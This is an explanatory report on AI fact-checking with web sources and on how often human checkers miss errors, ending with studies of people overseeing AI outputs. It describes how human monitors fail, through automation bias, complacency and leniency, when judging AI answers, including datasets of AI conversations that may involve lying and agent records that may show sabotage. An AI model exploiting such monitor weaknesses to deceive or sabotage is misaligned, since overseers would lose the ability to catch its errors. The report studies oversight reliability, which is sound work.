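Evidence can also lose its effect when surrounded by irrelevant text. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models a claim and the right evidence, surrounded by filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They varied the total length from very roughly 1,500 to 12,000 words and moved the evidence from the beginning to the end in eleven steps. The models were generally more accurate when the evidence came first or last than in the middle, and longer texts mostly reduced their accuracy.

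The small model Qwen2.5-7B judged claims less accurately with badly placed evidence than with none. On one set of claims, half of them true, it was right 62% of the time without evidence, 82% with the evidence alone, and 52%, about the same as guessing, with the evidence in the middle of the longest text. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B was right 64% of the time without evidence and at least 76% with the evidence in the middle, whatever the text's length.

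Real search results are harder in one respect, because the surrounding text is usually about the same topic rather than an unrelated one. Developers can give the model fewer passages and put the best ones first or last. But fewer passages leave less room for counter-evidence, and the program has to pick out the best passages before the model has assessed them.

### False pages and copied pages

So far the sources were sound, but many checkers do little to confirm that. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) reports that automated fact-checkers often take the text they retrieve at face value, or treat its position in the search results as a sign of credibility. This is partly because early research used Wikipedia as the only source and assumed it was reliable, so the systems had no need to compare publishers.

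A more basic reason is that a search is meant to give the model information it doesn't have, so the model has to let what it reads change its answer. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that this openness is useful and that the difficulty is knowing what not to be persuaded by. The wording of a page is little help, because a false statement can be as fluent and sober as a true one. Filters that look for hidden instructions to an AI don't help either, because a page can mislead a model with a false statement alone.

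Some misleading pages are rumours, satire, propaganda or advertising written for people, and a few are written to lure automated buyers. Euronews reported in July 2026 that chatbots were citing material from an outlet under EU sanctions (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*). Honest pages can also mislead. For example, a scientific paper may stay online after its journal has retracted it, and copies on other sites may carry no retraction notice.

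Comparing several sources is the usual protection, but it works only if the sources are independent. Suppose a web page is wrong about museum opening hours one time in ten. If five pages make their mistakes independently, all five will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If four of them copied the fifth, all five will be wrong one time in ten, and the checker will see the same agreement. Schlichtkrull notes that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together. A program can easily find exact copies, but a paraphrase is harder to trace to its origin, and language models have made paraphrasing very easy.

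### Background checks on publishers

A person who doubts a page may look up who runs the site. A media background check is a short text that summarizes this information for an AI system or a reader. It describes a publisher's history, owners, funding and political leaning, and lists false stories the publisher has run.

Schlichtkrull tested how much such information helps. In 60 invented scenarios, an AI research agent had found a misleading document about a topic such as a charity, an investment or a medical treatment, and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. The test covered 19 models from 2025 or earlier. Some runs added a sentence that refuted the document, some added a background check on its source, and some added both:

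| What the model received | Misleading documents passed on (average of 19 models) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% | 62% | 98% |
| With a refutation | 39% | 3% | 77% |
| With a background check | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| With both | 5% | 0% | 32% |

The background check helped more than the refutation on average, perhaps because a model given two contradictory documents still has to choose between them. Larger models were not generally better. With a refutation, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 passed along 3% of the documents, and the 405-billion-parameter version passed along 20%.

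These are only miss rates, because all 60 documents were misleading. The test didn't measure how many sound documents the same warnings would make a model reject. The warnings were also always correct and about the document in question, and in practice someone has to write them first.

AI systems don't yet write background checks on sources very well. Nichols and colleagues had eight models write them for 200 news outlets and compared the results with those on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers rate publishers. Even when the models had a collection of web documents about the outlets, their checks agreed with only 25% to 30% of the facts in the volunteers' versions and contradicted 5% to 10%. Without the documents, agreement was at most about three percentage points lower. Some of the missing facts may not matter much, and the volunteers can be wrong too. But a background check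 is itself a check against sources, so it can fail in the same ways as any other.

Checking a source's background also does not replace checking the claim, because good newspapers make mistakes and an outlet with a poor record may be the first to report something true.

### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation can also be wrong when the source is reliable, because the source may not contain the claim attributed to it. A checker that tests only whether a claim has a citation, or whether the link works, will miss this error.

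The largest recent measurement covers news assistants rather than fact-checkers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study in which journalists rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. Sourcing problems were the most common. They affected 31% of the answers and included cases in which an assistant attributed a false claim to a publisher.

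The average combines very different rates for different products. The full report by the EBU and BBC gives 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. All these figures describe the products of 2025, and "sourcing" covers more than citations that don't support a claim. Still, the figures are a good reason to open the source before relying on a citation.

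### Would a checker do better without sources?

Despite these failures, the evidence is against having a model rely on what it learned in training instead of consulting sources, at least for recent events. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 3,578 claims about politics and finance in five languages. The claims came from posts on the social network X to which volunteers had attached a correction or context, known as a Community Note. The study used only notes that users with differing views had rated as helpful.

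Three of the models could search the web. The scores in this table run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to performance on true claims and on false ones (a measure called macro-F1). In the last two columns, the models also received links to the sources that the note's author had cited:

| Model | Best score without the web | With web search | With the notes' sources as well | Largest declines from adding these sources |
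|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 54.8 | 75.6 | 77.1 | French politics (−1.3), Spanish politics (−0.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 78.1 | 77.5 | Japanese finance (−8.2), French finance (−5.4) |
| Grok 4.3 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 85.8 | Spanish finance (−4.5), Japanese finance (−0.9) |

The weakest model with web access, GPT-5-nano, scored 75.6 overall, while the best model without it scored 71.6. Longer reasoning improved scores much less reliably. It raised the scores of GPT-5-nano and Grok 4.3 by more than 16 points but lowered those of Gemini and both Qwen models tested.

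The advantage didn't hold for every language and topic. On French finance, GPT-5-nano scored 59.5 with web search, lower than several models scored without it, and searching improved Grok's score by only 0.3 points over reasoning alone. The test probably also favours web search, because the models searched months after the posts appeared, when corrections were already online. A checker judging a rumour in its first hour would find fewer corrections.

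The sources from the notes helped two models slightly. Gemini's overall score fell, but the decline was too small to be statistically significant. Its score fell in six of the ten combinations of language and topic: finance in Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese, and politics in English and Japanese. The largest drops, in Japanese and French finance, are uncertain because there were only 127 and 106 claims in those groups.

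Bad sources are probably not the reason for these declines. Gemini hardly ever cited the recommended websites, either before or after it received the links. After receiving them, it cited fewer pages overall, and Singh and colleagues suggest that it stopped running general searches that had been finding useful local evidence. The other two models cited the recommended sites much more often once they had the links.

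Those two models' scores rose surprisingly little, by two points or less, even though the models received the notes from which the researchers had derived the answer key. Some of the remaining errors may be errors in the key, because when the researchers independently judged a sample of the claims, they disagreed with it on about one in ten.

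## How many errors do human reviewers miss, and why?

People supplied most of the reference answers used to score tests, AI judges and search programs, but people also make mistakes when they check work. To measure these mistakes, researchers plant errors in a piece of work and count how many of them reviewers report. In trials of scientific peer review, a typical reviewer missed about 70% of the planted errors.

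### Planted errors in scientific papers

Journals ask outside experts, called reviewers, to advise the editor on whether to publish a paper. With the authors' permission, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. According to their summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997), the median reviewer commented on two of the eight. Smith (1997) adds in *Peer review*, a *BMJ* editorial, that 16% of the reviewers spotted none and nobody spotted more than five.

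Godlee and her colleagues were mainly testing two reforms: hiding authors' names from reviewers and asking reviewers to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers found. One group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and their results were similar to the others', so the low numbers are probably not a side effect of the experiment.

William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine drug, put ten major errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. About 200 of them reviewed it, and on average they found 34% of the major errors. About two thirds did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

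In a larger trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. Each paper had nine major errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, still reports that reviewers find a quarter to a third of planted errors.

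Reviewers may notice errors that they don't report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a participant in a *BMJ* experiment recalled telling the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. Any other errors in that paper would be counted as missed in a trial. But this can't explain most of the misses, because reviewers who had a higher opinion of the paper had no such reason to stop listing errors, and they reported fewer. In Baxt's trial, the reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%.

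A journal can also make the right decision even when its reviewers miss most of the errors, because one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the *BMJ* trial, found that untrained reviewers identified an average of 2.13 of nine major errors at one stage, but 76% recommended rejection. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each error, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one in a paper with nine errors, but only a 30% chance in a paper with one. A paper with a single serious flaw is therefore much more likely to get through review than these test papers were.

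Training helped reviewers in the *BMJ* trial find more errors, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Some reviewers taught themselves from a package and others attended a workshop. On the next test paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the control group. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). Every test paper was full of errors, so the trial can't show whether training made reviewers more discerning or only stricter.

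*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a Cochrane review of ten trials, estimates that untrained reviewers find 2.7 out of nine errors and that trained reviewers find about half an error more. Cochrane has little confidence in the estimated improvement, which comes from a single trial.

Choosing reviewers by their credentials may not help much either. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Most characteristics, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict higher ratings. Susan van Rooyen and colleagues, also in the 1997 abstracts, found slightly higher ratings for reviewers with training in statistics or epidemiology. But a good rating from an editor doesn't necessarily mean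 the reviewer found the errors.

### Planted errors in spreadsheets and code

A peer reviewer usually can't rerun the research, whereas someone checking a spreadsheet can see every formula. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to find eight errors planted in a spreadsheet and took steps to keep them from rushing. Working alone, the students caught 63% of the errors and overestimated how well they had done.

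*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that participants in nine spreadsheet experiments caught an average of 60% of the errors. Some errors were much harder to find than others. In one experiment, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 40% found a typical error, fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest, and more than 40% missed even the simplest errors. Another study found that experienced people inspected spreadsheets faster than others but caught no more errors.

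Panko contrasts these results with how accurately people write a formula or a line of code, which they get right 95% to 99% of the time. Code inspectors working alone find only 20% to 40% of the errors. Omissions are especially hard to find, presumably because nothing on the page looks wrong.

In an online experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022, *Less is More*) asked 150 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program. The researchers had planted two security flaws in it. The program protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly, and it logged an error message containing sensitive information. Of the 33 participants who received no special instructions, seven found the password flaw and one found the logging flaw. That person worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about this mistake.

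Another group of 41 knew that the researchers were interested in security problems. In this group, 61% found the password flaw and 46% found the leak. With security instructions, the share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues say that participants who received these instructions were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure refers to the odds.

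| Work checked | Checkers | Planted errors | Missed by one checker, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical paper (Godlee) | 221 peer reviewers | 8 | 75% (median) |
| Medical paper (Baxt) | about 200 peer reviewers | 10 major | 66% |
| Three medical papers (Schroter and colleagues) | 607 peer reviewers | 9 major in each | 67% to 71% |
| Spreadsheet (Panko) | 60 students | 8 | 37% |
| Program code, no hint (Braz and colleagues) | 33 participants | 2 | 88% |
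| Program code, told to look for security problems | 41 participants | 2 | 46% |

The researchers chose the errors, and some were much harder to find than others, so the table doesn't show that students are better checkers than scientists. The table also omits false alarms, so it can't show how much sound work these checkers would have rejected.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators on long shifts missed many of the signals on their screens. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with an artificial task and published the results in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened only a couple of dozen times an hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and slightly more than a quarter in the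 rest of the two-hour session.

The double steps were just as easy to see in the second hour, so the change was in the watchers. Psychologists call this change the vigilance decrement, and they disagree about how much of it comes from people becoming less able to detect a signal and how much from their becoming more reluctant to report one. Judith See and colleagues concluded in a 1995 meta-analysis that people do become less able to tell signals from other events in many tasks, though by how much depends on the task. The same distinction applies to lenient AI judges, which may fail to detect an error or may detect it and not report it.

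Mackworth's result applies most directly to people who watch a stream of similar items for an occasional problem, such as a reviewer working through an AI monitor's alerts. It is weaker evidence about people who check a paper or a program, because they can set their own pace and reread a passage, whereas a radar signal soon disappears.

### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for a tool. The researchers varied only how often an image contained one:

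| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, the volunteers stopped searching each image sooner. Stopping early saved time and was usually right, because most of the images contained no tool.

Critics suggested that many of these misses were accidental keypresses, because someone who has answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row may press that key again before noticing the tool. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect nearly disappeared. Wolfe's group later repeated the test with images more like real luggage, and the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves.

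Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) added X-rays from women with breast cancer to the normal work of a screening clinic, where few women have cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

For human checkers, the miss rate therefore depends on the base rate, although the formula for precision treats the two as separate. A checker who misses 10% of the errors in a test set where half the items are wrong may miss a much larger share when only one item in a hundred is wrong. Most planted-error trials put several errors into one document, so they probably underestimate how often reviewers miss rare errors.

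### Errors that nobody asked about

People looking for one thing can overlook another in plain sight. In one experiment, many viewers who were counting the passes in a basketball video didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) tried a version of this on 24 radiologists, who searched chest scans for small growths in the lungs. The last scan contained a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla. Twenty of the 24 (83%) didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that many had looked straight at it.

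The gorilla that the radiologists missed didn't matter medically, but *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites cases where experts overlooked findings that did. In one, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists asked to rule out a melanoma, a type of cancer, missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye. In another, specialists reading brain scans in the usual way overlooked lesions that other readers found in the same images when told to look for them. Experience doesn't seem to protect against this, and may make it worse by narrowing what an expert looks for.

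The experiment by Braz and colleagues fits this explanation. Participants who were given no hint often said they had missed the leak because they were concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. Three who missed the password flaw said finding such problems wasn't their responsibility. Lack of knowledge was another common reason for missing it, and telling reviewers to look for security problems can't fully make up for that.

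Finding one error can also make a checker less likely to find the next. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, because the first find seems to satisfy the searcher. Stopping early only partly explains this. Shin cites eye-tracking research in which radiologists often looked at the second abnormality and still didn't report it. In code review or peer review, explaining the first error may also leave less time to look for others.

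Braz and colleagues considered whether reviewers stopping after they found one flaw could explain the results. They recalculated as if everyone who had found one flaw had found both, and the instruction to look for security problems still made a significant difference.

### Fatigue, time pressure and workload

People often blame missed errors on overwork, which can mean fatigue, time pressure or a high workload. Fatigue depends on how long someone has been working. Time pressure means having too little time for each item. Workload is how much a person has to attend to, and it can be too high even in the first minute of a shift. Rest reduces fatigue, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has only two minutes to read a long file.

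The evidence on time pressure comes mainly from software. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that inspectors find fewer errors when they go through code faster. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, participants who took longer were more likely to find the leak, though they may have taken longer partly because those who found it had to write it up. Participants who reported more interruptions were less likely to find it. Neither time nor interruptions clearly affected whether participants found the password flaw, perhaps because people who knew about MD5 recognised the problem at once.

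People can make more errors when they have too little work as well as too much. Panko's 2016 paper reproduces a table by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, specialists in human error, that shows how much stress raises a person's normal error rate. On tasks that require diagnosis and decisions, moderately high stress multiplies the rate by five for experienced people and by ten for novices. Very low stress, as in an uneventful job, doubles the normal rate.

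A study of Israeli parole hearings is probably the most famous evidence that fatigue affects expert judgement. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session, but the share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision to leave the prisoner where he is.

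Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeeded less often anyway, usually came last in each group. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

Andreas Glöckner (2016) offered a different explanation. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will make mostly short, unfavourable rulings at the end of a session. In his simulations, this produced part of the decline without any fatigue. The drop from 65% to almost nothing is also far larger than most effects in psychology, which is a reason for doubt. Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, the original study couldn't be used to calculate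 a miss rate, because nobody knows which rulings were wrong.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many warnings that they stop taking them seriously. The best measurements come from hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about problems such as allergies or dangerous drug combinations. Doctors can usually override the warning and prescribe the drug anyway. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

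Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors in outpatient care had overridden about 53% of the alerts studied. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. For instance, an alert may warn against combining two drugs that the patient has already taken together for years without harm. So a high override rate can mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings, that the software is giving bad ones, or both.

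Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Doctors were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders differ from other patients, but the finding about repeats suggests that doctors learn to dismiss warnings they have seen before.

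Dismissing alerts is sometimes a reasonable response to a poor detector. If nine in ten alerts are false, as can easily happen when errors are rare, a person who dismisses all of them without reading is right 90% of the time but misses every error the detector caught. Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more errors can therefore backfire, because the extra false alarms may take up more attention than the extra catches are worth.

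### The figures engineers assume

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear power plant need numbers for human error, just as they need failure rates for pumps. Swain and Guttmann supplied them in a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1983), which became a standard reference for human reliability analysis. It includes estimates of how often a person who checks someone else's work will fail to notice an error:

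| Type of check | Assumed miss rate |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written instructions | 10% |
| Routine check without written instructions | 20% |
| Special one-off check, where something has put the checker on the alert | 5% |
| Check that requires active involvement, such as taking a measurement | 1% |

If an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 100 times, and a colleague with a checklist misses one such error in ten, the valve stays in the wrong position once in 1,000 times. This assumes that whatever caused the operator's error does not affect the colleague's chance of missing it.

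These figures are rough estimates. Swain and Guttmann had few measurements from nuclear plants, so they relied largely on their own judgement and extrapolated from other industries and military work. They gave these estimates an uncertainty factor of five in each direction, so an estimate of 10% represents a range of 2% to 50%. Stress can also raise the miss rate, and the multiplier of five for moderately high stress would turn 10% into 50%.

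The estimates are also much lower than the miss rates for peer reviewers. A plant worker with written instructions knows which valve to check and what position it should be in, while a peer reviewer has to work out what might be wrong. The handbook's 10% may be reasonable for someone confirming that an AI agent saved a file in the right folder, but it would be a poor assumption for someone deciding whether the agent's research is sound.

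### What helps

Telling reviewers what kind of error to look for is the easiest improvement with good evidence. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, it raised the detection rate for planted flaws by 42 percentage points. But it helps only with errors somebody has thought of, and it might make reviewers less likely to notice anything else, by the same mechanism that made people miss the gorilla. The experiment didn't test for this side effect.

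Checklists added surprisingly little. Braz and colleagues gave some participants a general security checklist along with the instruction, and gave others a short one written for this particular piece of code:

| Instructions | Found the leak | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 46% | 68% |

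None of the differences between the last three rows is statistically significant, but with 35 to 41 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Of the 76 participants with a checklist, 32 said it had helped them. Braz and colleagues cite one earlier study in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and others that found no significant difference. Cochrane found that emails reminding peer reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how complete the published papers are.

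Breaks work well against the vigilance decrement. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they performed about as well throughout as at the start. Telling them after each signal whether they had caught it also helped, as did a mid-session telephone message urging them to do better. Code reviewers did worse when interrupted, but an interruption makes a reviewer lose track of how the parts of a program fit together, while someone watching a dial has nothing to keep in mind between signals.

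Planting practice targets helps reviewers catch rare errors. Airport X-ray machines, for example, add images of weapons to scans of real luggage and then display a message that it was a test. In laboratory experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets, even later when targets were rare. This also led to more false alarms. The trade-off is good at an airport, where rechecking a bag takes a minute, but less so where an expert needs an afternoon to check each false alarm.

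*Thinking is Bad* recommends inspecting smaller batches, with at most 200 lines of code and about two hours per inspection. This is a rule of thumb from software companies, and there is no precise estimate of how many more errors it catches. Inspection is also slow. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) mentions that students took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas. Panko cites a survey of two organisations whose spreadsheets contained more than 4,000 formulas on average. At the students' pace, inspecting one of these would take about 150 hours if all the formulas were different. Many are copies of each other, which reduces the work. Even so, one careful reading would still miss a considerable share of the errors.

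## Do people catch the mistakes of an AI they supervise?

Many safety plans, and some laws, rely on people to catch an AI's mistakes. In most experiments with planted errors, the reviewers saw no verdict from a machine, but people who supervise an AI usually see its answer before settling on their own. This affects which errors they miss. In a large study from October 2026, an AI's suggestions hardly changed how often people were right overall. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people were right about a fifth of the time with its suggestions and more than a third of the time without them.

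### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) measured how often students overlooked problems in this way while watching simulated flight instruments. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. Students with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, although their instruments showed all of them.

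Complacency means checking a machine less closely because it has worked well so far. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed fewer failures of an automated system if it had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied. This happened only when people were also doing other tasks, so they may become complacent partly to save attention for work that seems to need it more.

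A reviewer with automation bias may be fully alert, but does better than usual when the machine is right and worse than usual when it is wrong. Inattention is different because a tired or distracted reviewer makes more mistakes of every kind. To measure automation bias, researchers have to score the items the machine got right separately from the ones it got wrong, and compare both scores with how people do without the machine.

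Many experiments lack part of this comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. These gaps overstate the harm of wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones.

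### How an average hides missed errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, made the full comparison on 3,957 items from eight datasets, chosen because both people and AI make many mistakes on them. The items included factual questions, conversations in which an AI might be lying, plans that might be unsafe for a robot to carry out, and records of agents that might be sabotaging their work. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters, three for each item in each of three conditions, and took the most common of the three answers as the human verdict.

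In one condition, raters worked without help. In another, Anthropic's model Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short argument for each, in random order and without saying which it preferred. In the remaining condition, Google's model Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater, who could change anything. The results were these, with the column for items the model got right worked out from the study's other figures:

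| Condition | Raters right where the model was right | Raters right where the model was wrong | Raters right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, items split by Sonnet's answers | 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Suggestions from Sonnet | 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, items split by Gemini's answers | 77.7% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 89.2% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Out of every 1,000 items, Sonnet got about 653 right and 347 wrong. With its suggestions, the raters answered about 48 more items correctly among those Sonnet got right and about 56 fewer among those it got wrong, so their overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

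Whether the average goes up or down depends on how often the AI is wrong. Writing e for the AI's error rate, g for the raters' gain in accuracy where it is right and l for their loss where it is wrong:

change in overall accuracy = (1 − e) × g − e × l

Sonnet's suggestions raise reviewers' accuracy by 7.3 points on items where the AI is right and lower it by 16.1 points where it is wrong, so on average they raise accuracy overall if the AI is wrong on less than 31% of the items. If both effects stayed the same and the AI were wrong on only 5%, overall accuracy would rise by about six points. A company would then conclude that the suggestions were helping, even though its reviewers were doing much worse on the items the AI got wrong than they would have without it.

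Raters who answered wrongly may not have repeated the AI's mistake, since some questions have several wrong answers. The results for robot plans are easier to read as miss rates. Raters missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's suggestions and 15.1% with Gemini's smaller questions. With help, they also got better at recognising safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more lenient.

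Raters often missed the right answer even when it was among the suggestions they saw. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on the conversations about lying and 16% on a dataset about emotional intelligence. There were at most three suggestions, so picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answers that a model prefers also tend to look convincing to people. Gemini's method had a different problem. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions itself, which left the raters with little to do except approve its answers.

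Shi and colleagues call their comparison observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. Some groups were small, with only 11 people rating the robot plans without help. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the kind of help from the effect of the model. But less able raters in the assisted groups are unlikely to explain the main result, because those groups did better than the others when the model was right.

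Shi and colleagues also found and corrected two faults in their data that show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. On one dataset, the data for raters without help included some older ratings. This gave that group about seven votes per question, compared with about three for the others, and made it look better than it was. On another dataset, the grading program discarded 26% of the answers from raters without help because the answers were in an unexpected format.

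People and AI did make different mistakes. If someone could always pick whichever answer was right, unaided raters and Sonnet would together reach 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. With raters who had seen Sonnet's suggestions, this ceiling drops to about 72%. Shi and colleagues also tested 260 ways of choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly based on how confident each was. Even with the rule that worked best on the test items, these were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

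### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Giving people time to check an AI's answer may not help either. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and estimated again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate.

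After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants often treated a lack of evidence against the answer as support for it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

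Some increase in confidence after doing research is reasonable. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no error should then raise their confidence from 75% to 81%, while someone who finds one should lower it to zero. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 57%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants either missed the evidence against the answer or gave it too little weight. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

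Participants were also no more accurate than GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. Those who did their own research were right on 74%, and those who also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research were right on 73%. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Experts who examined the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought that only 39% of the suggested questions would point a layperson towards the right answer. The model dates from 2023, and the participants were not specialists. Experts checking work in their own field may do considerably better.

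Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which had encouraged hopes for this kind of oversight. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, though, they did best when they hadn't talked to the model, and they gave more wrong answers after longer conversations. Harder questions would presumably lead to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy can do better than the person or the model alone without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning, and it provides less oversight as models come to know more than the people checking them.

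### Forming a view first

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. An AI gave a recommendation on each, and the researchers told participants it had been 96% accurate in testing.

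The researchers made the AI less accurate as the session went on. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, then on 50%, and on none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The others listened and gave a verdict first, then saw the recommendation and could change their verdict.

Accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten, where the AI was always wrong. Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't prevent the drop. On the last ten, participants who did this ended up right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that giving a verdict first does harm, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

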